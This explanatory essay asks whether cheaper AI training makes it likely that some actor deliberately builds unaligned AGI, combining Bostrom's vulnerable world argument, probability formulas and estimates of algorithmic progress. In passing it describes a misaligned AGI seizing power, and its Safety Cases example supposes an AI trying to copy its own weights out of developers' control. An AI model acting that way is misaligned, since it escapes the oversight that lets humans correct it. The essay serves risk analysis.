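# Counting how many actors could build AGI as training costs fall

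## The argument that someone will eventually build unaligned AGI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. They run enormous numbers of examples through a network of adjustable values, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights when the output misses its target. Training requires compute, meaning the specialized chips, software and data centers that do the calculating. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. At the start of 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

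An aligned system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values, and an unaligned (or misaligned) one tends to use them against those intentions or values. Depending on the context, these may be the intentions of the developer, the user, or society as a whole. The argument below concerns the most extreme case, AGI that will not serve or answer to humans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reason to fear such an AGI. Power and resources help with almost any final goal, and an AGI that dominated humanity could pursue its own goal without interference. An AGI that obeys a tyrant is a different danger, since it concentrates power in human hands.

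The argument that somebody will deliberately build unaligned AGI has three steps. First, the price of any given AI capability falls over time, so more actors can afford it. Second, those actors want different things. Third, once there are enough of them, at least one will choose to build unaligned AGI even if almost all the others refuse. An actor here is a company, state, group or person that decides for itself whether to build an AI system, and a capable actor is one with the money, chips, staff and know-how to build AGI.

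Past training costs give the first step some support. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect": as training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. In 2020 the compute to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which gives both figures, also cites an estimate that 29 organizations had by then trained models with more compute than GPT-3. But these are prices for matching an existing model. Efficiency gains also increase what a large budget buys, so the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first. The first step therefore predicts that a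 growing number of actors will reach any given level of capability, but later than the biggest spender.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that once some actors can create advanced AI agents, more and more will be able to, and that without coordination their beliefs, values and incentives will vary a lot. Larger numbers then raise the risk that somebody fails to make a system safe, but only to the extent that safety depends on the builder's care. If safe systems were the easy default, even careless builders would mostly produce them. This would not stop someone who wants unaligned AGI, because they could choose not to use even an easy method of alignment.

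*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) states the third step as a formal proposition that, without licensing to restrict the technology, "malevolent use of AGI is a certainty". The proof assumes that malevolent people have free access to AGI, for instance through an app to which the user just adds goals, and that some of them want mass destruction. The conclusion follows more or less by definition from these two assumptions, so any dispute is about whether they hold.

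### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

The classic version of the third step is about nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have such weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever had one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could release the energy of the atom by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

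In this counterfactual, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger at once and tries to keep the idea secret, but fails. Persuading his colleagues to stop publishing means telling them why, which spreads the idea, and scientists abroad would find it independently anyway. A government could close physics departments or confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would already have hidden a supply. Bombs start destroying cities. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under police raids and constant monitoring, while in the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb any more.

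Bostrom draws from this the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary widely, and some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident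 that it is false.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, ending civilization takes hundreds of people who each destroy a city, and they don't need to coordinate. Bostrom writes that the existence of hundreds of such people "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly selected person would want to do it. The law of large numbers is the theorem that over many independent trials, the share with a given outcome settles close to its probability. So if one person in a million would set off a bomb, a country of 50 million people should contain about 50 of them. Bostrom finds it plausible that the real share of undeterrable people is above one in a million. The theorem only converts this share into a number of people, and the share itself is a judgement about human character. He supports that judgement with a list of familiar motives, such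 as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, and with the cases of Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes passages in which he describes most individual bad actors as disturbed people whose behavior is unpredictable almost by definition, and worries that the unskilled among them would gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier.

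The number of actors needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two cases in which a semi-skilled team of five works for a year. In the first, the team makes one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive in such a world. In the second, the team makes a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, and civilization would probably last only a few years. If unaligned AGI is as dangerous as people fear, it is like the pathogen, and a single builder is enough to destroy civilization.

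Where one willing person suffices, improving people's motives prevents disaster only if it shrinks the apocalyptic residual, the set of people willing to cause mass destruction, to zero. Even across the whole range of technologies that could put mass destruction in ordinary hands, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. The number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, and a halving covers only about a third of one.

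The argument is much weaker when few actors have the capability. Bostrom says that if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to have the means. A handful becomes frightening when ordinary motives push towards the harmful act, as when each side in a crisis fears that the other will strike first. He treats this as a separate type of vulnerability and, in a note, applies it to advanced AI, where the leader in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Such a race could occur among a few actors, even if none of them were apocalyptic.

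The thought experiment also differs from AGI because its remark about large numbers concerns people picked at random. An organization able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one AI system is very different from a random person, since it has investors or ministers, a large staff and a lot to lose. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), which also borrows the comparison with easier nuclear weapons, uses the term "Big Compute" for this arrangement, in which a few developers have huge, visible data centers that regulators can watch. It anticipates an alternative in which far more people can train smaller models, with less chance of anyone noticing. The more AI moves that way, the more the capable actors will resemble the general population, and the better the reasoning about random people will apply.

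### A crowd of builders

Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, applied the idea to AGI directly. Her post describes a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Four conditions would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software, and not compute, is what holds AI progress back. The missing ingredient is then an idea, which others can copy.
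- Individuals soon get access to much more compute, and the step from today's methods to unsafe AGI turns out to be shorter than the step to safe AGI.
- Organizations struggle to keep their software secret for long, either because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get at it.

The intuition came from watching machine learning, where large organizations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. The field also had strong norms of openness. Bergal adds a related scenario in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world against unsafe AGI that follows soon after.

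The evidence since then is mixed. The cost of a leading system suggests that most actors still lack the compute to work at the frontier. But Bengio and colleagues point to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is cheap and can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher is closed. Together with methods for spreading training across many sites, it increasingly lets actors with fewer resources develop powerful systems. However, distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself take anyone past the frontier. This fits better with followers staying close behind the leaders than with an amateur reaching AGI first.

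One reader of Bergal's post doubted that the world would reach the point where many people can build AGI. A couple of people will be able to build it first, and one of them probably will, after which things will get a lot better or a lot worse very quickly. A reply guessed that each capable actor has on average about a 0.01 chance of building unaligned AGI, perhaps because of laws or a widely shared understanding of the risk, in which case unaligned AGI arrives when there are around 100 capable actors. Another comment questioned the 0.01 figure, citing conversations with two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was prepared to "walk over bodies" to build it. The commenter more or less conceded that two people are too few to generalize from.

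### Accident, misjudgement and purpose

"Unsafe AGI" here includes systems that nobody meant to be unsafe. Separating three routes to it helps in counting actors, because a different share of actors would take each route.

In an accident, the builder wants an aligned system but wrongly believes it has one, because the technology has a flaw the builder hasn't seen. Bengio and colleagues give a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to find the coin. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which Bostrom uses to illustrate hidden technological risk, went wrong in a similar way on a larger scale. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute,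 but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

A well-meaning actor can also see the danger but weigh it badly. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead with the test anyway, for fear of a German bomb. Carlsmith worries about the number of actors mostly for similar reasons. Some will be overconfident that their systems are safe, some will tolerate more risk, and some will care more about profit or power than about harm to society. He expects people to be tempted to deploy misaligned systems that seem to behave well, not ones that are obviously useless to them. When many well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step alone, the most mistaken one tends to take it, a pattern philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

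The third route is to build unaligned AGI on purpose, accepting or even wanting a system that will not serve or answer to humans. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes AI that is dangerous "on purpose" from AI that is dangerous "by mistake", and *The AI risk repository* (2024) used that scheme as the starting point for its classification of causes. Yampolskiy considers the deliberate kind the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against, since a malicious designer can also include every other kind of flaw. He adds that critics who dismiss AI risk as a side effect of poor design have no answer to a system that is dangerous by design. This second point is the better reason to treat the routes separately, because progress in alignment research could make accidents rare without stopping someone who builds unaligned AGI deliberately.

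Bengio and colleagues mention possible motives for deliberately building unaligned AGI: malicious intent, the belief that less human control over AI is desirable (successionists, for example, hold that AI should replace humanity as its rightful heir), and emotional attachment to AI systems, which might lead people to remove restrictions on ethical grounds. They stress that nobody knows how common such motives are, and they describe unintended misalignment as the more common concern. The argument from numbers, as discussed here, is about deliberate attempts. Misjudgement is mainly useful as a comparison. It is presumably more likely per actor, since an actor can misjudge without wanting humanity to lose control.

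Estimating the risk from the deliberate route requires three quantities. N is the number of capable actors at a given time. The willingness probability p is the chance that one capable actor deliberately tries to build unaligned AGI. It can be a single overall chance or a yearly one, and even a small yearly chance adds up over decades. The stopping probability d is the chance that someone prevents an attempted build or makes it harmless. If all the actors were alike and independent, the chance that at least one of them tried would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. A rising N may also lower d, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the spread of AI that can assist with AI research increases the number of actors able to work at the frontier and makes a coordinated pause harder. Yampolskiy reports a contrary hope that an early, benevolent superintelligence could prevent later malevolent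 ones. He thinks this may work but is very likely to fail, because the systems might arrive in the wrong order or because even a dominant AI would have practical limits.

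## What the formula says

The simplest way to find the chance that at least one actor deliberately builds unaligned AGI is to subtract the chance that nobody does from 1. An actor with a willingness probability of p holds back with probability 1 − p. Two such actors both hold back with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten actors with a p of 1 percent each, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of at least one attempt.

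The derivation assumes that all the actors are equally willing, since it uses the same p for each, and that they are independent, since it multiplies their probabilities. Independence means that one actor's choice doesn't affect another's and that no shared cause moves them all. Both assumptions are simplifications, because real companies and governments differ, and they watch and copy each other. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, gives the same formula for a group of AI subsystems that might each cause a disaster, and calls it naive. If developers catch one system competently trying to copy its own weights out of their control, they will probably watch similar systems more closely, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

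Treating the chance of an attempt as the chance of a catastrophe also assumes that one builder is enough to cause one. With 300 actors and a p of 1 percent, the expected number of builders is three. The chance of at least one is 95 percent, but the chance of ten or more is only about one in a thousand. Bostrom's city-destroyers have to number in the hundreds to end civilization, so a world could survive a few of them. Attempts can also fail. If each attempt has a probability d of being stopped, p(1 − d) replaces p. Stopping nine in ten attempts when p is 1 percent gives the same risk as stopping none when p is 0.1 percent.

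Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same expression for well-meaning agents who misjudge. Each agent estimates the value of an initiative with its own random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. In this model, p is calculated from the distribution of errors. Deliberate builders have no such distribution, so anyone who applies the formula to them has to get p from another source.

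### The product of N and p

When p is small, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and for a small p the terms after the first hardly matter. So (1 − p)^N, which equals e^(N ln(1 − p)), is close to e^(−Np). Leaving out the later terms makes the estimated risk slightly too low. For seven actors with a p of 10 percent, the approximation gives 50.3 percent and the exact formula gives 52.2 percent. For 100 actors with a p of 1 percent, the figures are 63.2 and 63.4 percent.

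In this version N and p appear only as a product, Np, which is the expected number of builders. Ten actors at 1 percent, a hundred at 0.1 percent and a thousand at 0.01 percent all have an Np of 0.1, so the total chance in each case is about 9.5 percent. While Np is well below 1, the total chance is nearly equal to Np, so doubling the number of actors nearly doubles it. Once Np is above 1, each extra actor adds less and less, because somebody has probably made an attempt already. The table gives the smallest number of actors that brings the total chance to a given level.

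| Chance that one actor builds (p) | Actors for a 50% total chance | Actors for 95% | Actors for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

As a rule of thumb, an even chance takes about 0.7/p actors, a 95 percent chance about 3/p and a 99 percent chance about 4.6/p. Going from an even chance to 95 percent takes only about four times as many actors, which is a small factor compared with the uncertainty about p, which could easily span several rows of the table. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* estimates that 29 organizations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. If all of them could build AGI and each had a 10 percent chance of deliberately building it unaligned, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 percent. With a p of 1 percent it would be 25 percent, and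 with a p of 0.1 percent it would be 3 percent. So nobody can be confident that "someone will do it" just from counting actors, unless the count is enormous or they already know p fairly well.

One can also start from a tolerable risk and calculate how low p has to be. With 100 actors, keeping the total chance under 1 percent requires a p of about 0.01 percent, or one in ten thousand, or less. With 1,000 actors, it requires about one in a hundred thousand. These limits are more reliable than the near-certainties in the table because they don't depend on independence, while the 95 and 99 percent figures do. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never be more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events influence one another. A hundred actors who each have a 0.01 percent chance therefore pose at most a 1 percent risk, even if they all copy each other.

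Well-meaning actors could lower their own p as their number grows. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, an agent should act only if its estimate of the initiative's value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. But an agent has to care about the common good to adopt such a rule, so an actor who wants humanity to lose has no reason to adopt it.

### A one in a hundred chance

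Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the guess of 0.01 in reply to Bergal's 2020 post and inferred that unaligned AGI would be built when there are around 100 capable actors. This is right as an average if actors become capable one at a time and each makes a single decision. Let m be the average number of actors up to and including the first builder. The first actor always counts as one. With probability p the count stops there, and with probability 1 − p it continues, adding m more actors on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p, or 100 when p is 0.01.

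The chance that at least one actor builds AGI is just over 50 percent with 69 actors and 63 percent with 100, which leaves a 37 percent chance that all 100 hold back. The median position of the first builder is therefore 69. The average is higher, at 100, because the first builder may come very late. There is about a 5 percent chance that none of the first 299 actors builds AGI, and about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the first 11 does.

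Because p stays at 0.01 in this calculation whatever has happened, the average wait after 100 actors have held back is still another 100 actors. In reality, 100 refusals would be good reason to think p was lower than 0.01 to begin with.

Shah's figure is also the chance that an actor who can build unaligned AGI does so for any reason, including by accident. Most of the restraints Shah had in mind, from laws to warning shots (smaller accidents that alert everyone), would mainly hold back people who would rather not cause a disaster. The commenter who challenged the figure thought accidents were even more likely than builds from strange motives. If deliberate builds made up, say, a tenth of Shah's 0.01, it would take 1,000 actors on average to get one, and the chance of at least one among 100 actors would be just under 10 percent.

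### A single chance and a chance per year

In these calculations, each actor decides once. Many versions of the argument instead use a chance per year or per decade, which can change the answer a lot.

In *Error and Terror*, the philosopher Phil Torres imagines a world of 10 billion morally good people, 500 of whom have a "Doomsday App" on their phones. Each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance of pressing the button in any given decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it in a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. In another example, all 10 billion people have the button, and each has a 0.000001 percent chance of pressing it by mistake. The expected number of presses is then 100, which makes doom almost certain.

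Both examples are about mistakes. Torres takes the distinction between "terror" and "error" from the astronomer Martin Rees and argues that error may be the greater threat, because anyone who might destroy the world on purpose might also do it by accident, and so might many people who would never want to. The arithmetic is the same for deliberate acts, but with a different p. Torres calls a 1 percent chance per decade "incredibly small", yet if each of 500 people has that chance, the expected number of presses in a decade is five. At 0.01 percent each, the group would have a 4.9 percent chance of ending the world within a decade.

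Torres quotes a remark by Rees that if there were "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", one person's irrational act or error could kill everyone. Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied. In Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees adds that such an extreme situation may be too unstable ever to be reached.

If p is a yearly chance, the total risk depends on actor-years, the number of actors multiplied by the number of years. The chance of at least one attempt in y years is 1 − (1 − p)^(Ny). If ten actors each have a 1 percent chance over all time, the chance of at least one builder is 9.6 percent. If they each have a 1 percent chance per year, the risk is 9.6 percent in the first year and 99.3 percent over 50 years. The 50-year figure is the same as for Torres's 500 people, because ten actors over 50 years make 500 actor-years.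 The table above also works for yearly chances, with actor-years in place of actors.

Flood maps cause the same confusion. *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1 in 100 chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year, or an average of once every 100 years, and that the name often misleads people. If the years are independent, a house by the river has a 26 percent chance of such a flood during a 30-year mortgage and a 63 percent chance over a century. The 63 percent matches the figure for Shah's 100 actors because both come from 100 independent trials at 1 percent.

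Whether to model an actor's chance of building AGI as a single chance or a yearly one depends on why it would build AGI. A single chance fits better if the motive is a settled conviction, because a willing actor will probably act soon after becoming capable, and one that has held back for five years will probably continue to do so. If willingness changes with new leaders, new owners, wars or grudges, a yearly chance is closer to the truth. The yearly formula treats each actor's choices in different years as independent, so it exaggerates the long-run risk from actors with settled convictions.

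*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts roughly ten technologically advanced states that know the whole nuclear fuel cycle but have not made a bomb. It gives each a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret weapons program, or about 5 percent a year in total, and compares this with the historical record. Four clear clandestine efforts have been uncovered since 1991, two of which began before that year. The other two, over 34 years, make about 0.06 a year, close to the assumed 0.05. This comparison checks the product Np even if nobody can estimate N or p separately. Two cases are very little evidence, but there is no comparable record for deliberate builders of unaligned AGI.

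A rate of 0.05 attempts a year gives an expected 0.5 attempts per decade. If detection methods improve only modestly, Allison and Herzog calculate between 0.17 and 0.40 undetected attempts per decade, depending on how fast AI improves. They convert these numbers into probabilities with the exponential formula, so 0.40 expected attempts become a 33 percent chance of at least one. In a worse scenario, where more states try because detection is weak, the expected number rises to 1.44 and the chance to 76 percent. They acknowledge that real decisions about nuclear weapons are not independent.

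John Sotos applies the yearly calculation to biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He asks how long technical civilizations last, which is a term in the Drake equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that humans might detect. So far only a few people have been able to end civilization, but biotechnology may give that power to thousands or millions.

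In the simplest form of the model, E people are able to set off a catastrophe, and each has the same chance P per year of doing so, on purpose or by accident. They act independently, and the first catastrophe ends civilization. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives Ey × ln(1 − P) = −0.69, where y is the median survival time. Since ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small, the median is about 0.7/(EP) years.

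In one of Sotos's examples, 10,000 people have the means and P, the yearly chance per person, is 10^−7, or one in ten million. The yearly risk is then about one in a thousand, and the cumulative risk reaches 1 percent in about ten years. The median survival time is about 700 years, compared with less than a year and a half for Torres's 500 people. The difference is due to the product of the number of people and the yearly chance per person, which is 0.001 in Sotos's example and about 0.5 in Torres's. If a million people had the means and P stayed the same, the cumulative risk would reach 1 percent in about five weeks, and the median survival time would be seven years. All these figures assume a constant number of people, but falling training costs would increase the number of capable actors.

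## How fast the price of a given AI capability falls

Training frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones existing at a given time, costs more every year, while the cost of matching any particular past system falls. Both trends can hold because the frontier keeps moving, whereas a fixed capability is a set level of performance, such as GPT-3's, whose price one can follow over the years.

Frontier training gets more expensive because developers mostly use efficiency gains to train better systems. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a company with 1,000 chips could train its old system on 100 of them, but it will usually use all 1,000 to train a better one, since its competitors can do the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. The number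 of FLOP a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3 times a year, so spending per model must have grown about 3.2 times a year.

If these trends held for three years after a $100 million frontier system was trained, and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a new frontier system would cost about $3.1 billion to train. Matching the original system would cost about $1.7 million. The argument that somebody will eventually build unaligned AGI depends on the cost of matching the original system.

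### The price rule

Two trends lower the price of a fixed capability. Hardware price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a FLOP buys, and it rises as training methods improve. If a capability takes F FLOP and a dollar buys D of them, training costs F/D dollars. A year later the capability takes fewer FLOP and each dollar buys more of them, so the cost falls by the product of the two gains. If both gains stay the same every year, they compound:

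cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)^t

The table applies this rule to a capability that costs $1 billion at first, with a hardware gain of 1.3 times a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $385 million | $57 million | $8.4 million | 7.2 |
| 3 times | $256 million | $17 million | $1.1 million | 5.1 |
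| 6 times | $128 million | $2.1 million | $35,000 | 3.4 |

After one year the highest and lowest prices differ by a factor of 3, and after five years by 3^5, or 243. By then the capability still costs as much as several large houses in an expensive city at the low rate, and about as much as a car at the high rate. Solving the rule for t gives the last column, which is the logarithm of the total price drop divided by the logarithm of the combined yearly gain. Because of the logarithms, the uncertainty looks much smaller in years than in dollars. Tripling the algorithmic gain from 2 to 6 only about halves the wait for a $1 million price.

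Most of the price drop in these examples comes from better algorithms. Over five years, a hardware gain of 1.3 times a year lowers the price by a factor of 3.7, while an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year lowers it by a factor of 243. The rule also assumes that the price keeps falling at the same rate forever, although chips will reach physical limits and researchers may run out of easy improvements.

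Falling FLOP requirements would also weaken any law or treaty that limits the size of training runs. If algorithmic progress cuts the required compute by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, so a limit just below 10^26 would no longer stop anyone from reaching that capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress and distributed training across many smaller data centers among the core difficulties in checking that countries keep to such a limit.

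### How researchers measure the rates

The hardware rate is easier to measure than the algorithmic rate. Analysts divide the speed of each new chip by its price and fit a trend over many years of releases. A gain of 1.3 times a year means that FLOP per dollar doubles about every 2.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues use a faster rate based on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip density doubles about every two years, which gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, or 1.4 times a year. With that rate and an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year, the $1 billion capability would cost about $730,000 after five years instead of $1.1 million, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

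The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to pick an old result and see how much less compute it takes to match it later. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. Mosaic offered to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the original cost, which implies that hardware and algorithms together improved by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Dividing by 1.3 for hardware leaves about 2.4 for algorithms, although a company's price also reflects its margins and its skill at running data centers.

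*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) instead used a statistical analysis of hundreds of past language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Over roughly a decade, this compounded to a factor of 22,000. This is the source of the figure "about three times a year." Later models tended to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. According to a critic whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, correcting for this might lower the total by about a factor of ten, which would put the yearly gain at a little over 2-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

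Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They first needed a measure of capability that works over many years, because most tests quickly become too easy. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to place model capability and test difficulty on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

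The next step was to relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the training methods, and k is how much capability extra compute adds. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods and data sources, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds 0.168 units of capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

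This central estimate is at the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. The first Llama family gives a gain of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

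A range of 1 to 50 is nearly useless in the price rule. A $1 billion capability would cost $269 million after five years if algorithms did not improve, and less than a dollar if they improved 50-fold each year. The second price is absurd, and it shows the danger of compounding a high rate from a short period over a longer one. Even the narrower range of 2 to 6 depends on the next five years resembling the last few.

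Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of the frontier trend, so an actor that can train on a stronger model's outputs may pay less than the measured rates suggest.

### Gains that depend on scale

The price rule assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone. Ho and colleagues assume this too because they lack the data to test it, but they mention that algorithms might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such a difference and found that some of the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

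A new method's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs C FLOP and the new one needs only C/10, the gain at C is 10. The gain may be different at other values of C.

The first experiments replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, and the encoding of each word's position. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped, so the total measured gain over an older type of network was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and a design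 that activates only part of the network at a time raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

The missing factor could come from improvements that matter more at larger scale, so the researchers trained two types of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM, a design from before 2017, reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, processes all the words of a passage together. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend holds at larger scales, switching from the LSTM to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 77 for the larger training runs of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023.

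The other improvement that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between network size and data. A 2020 paper on scaling had advised them to spend most of any increase in compute on larger networks. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction improved efficiency little in small training runs but by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

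Together with a factor of 2.6 from all the improvements that work equally well at any scale, these changes give an estimated total gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer architecture and the Chinchilla correction, a better recipe for using compute, account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

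The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If developers trained ever larger transformers without improving the design, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs trained with the same compute would widen every year. Progress would look exponential when measured against LSTMs, but there would be none when measured against earlier transformers. In an example by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves 63 percent a year against one baseline and 0 percent against another. Part of the historical rate may therefore reflect growing budgets rather than new ideas, and that part does not lower the price of a fixed capability.

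Developers with small budgets may also gain much less than the headline rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is about 1.3-fold a year, no faster than hardware improved. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets.

The effect on the price of a fixed capability is less direct, because the saving depends on how much compute the old method would have needed. By these estimates, a result that would have taken 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with the methods of 2012 took about 4 × 10^18 with those of 2023, a 3,360-fold saving that is available even to a small actor. But any further breakthrough starts from the smaller figure. If it followed the same pattern, interpolating between the two scales suggests a saving of somewhat under 200-fold. The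 price would then fall quickly while it was high and more slowly as it came within reach of small groups, so the last part of the fall would take longer than a constant rate implies. The price would also fall in jumps, because algorithms would improve efficiency by a factor near 1 in most years and by a huge factor in a few.

These numbers have several limitations. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than modern models have, so all the results for 2023 scale are extrapolated. LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. The experiments did not test better training data, and they only cover methods up to 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

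A modern AI chip gets through 10^16 FLOP in seconds, so no serious attempt to build AGI would be anywhere near that small. Even 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take one such chip only about a year. A newcomer with a few million dollars would train well above both figures, in a range where nobody has yet measured how the gains depend on scale. The finding is therefore better evidence against a uniform rate than for any particular lower rate.

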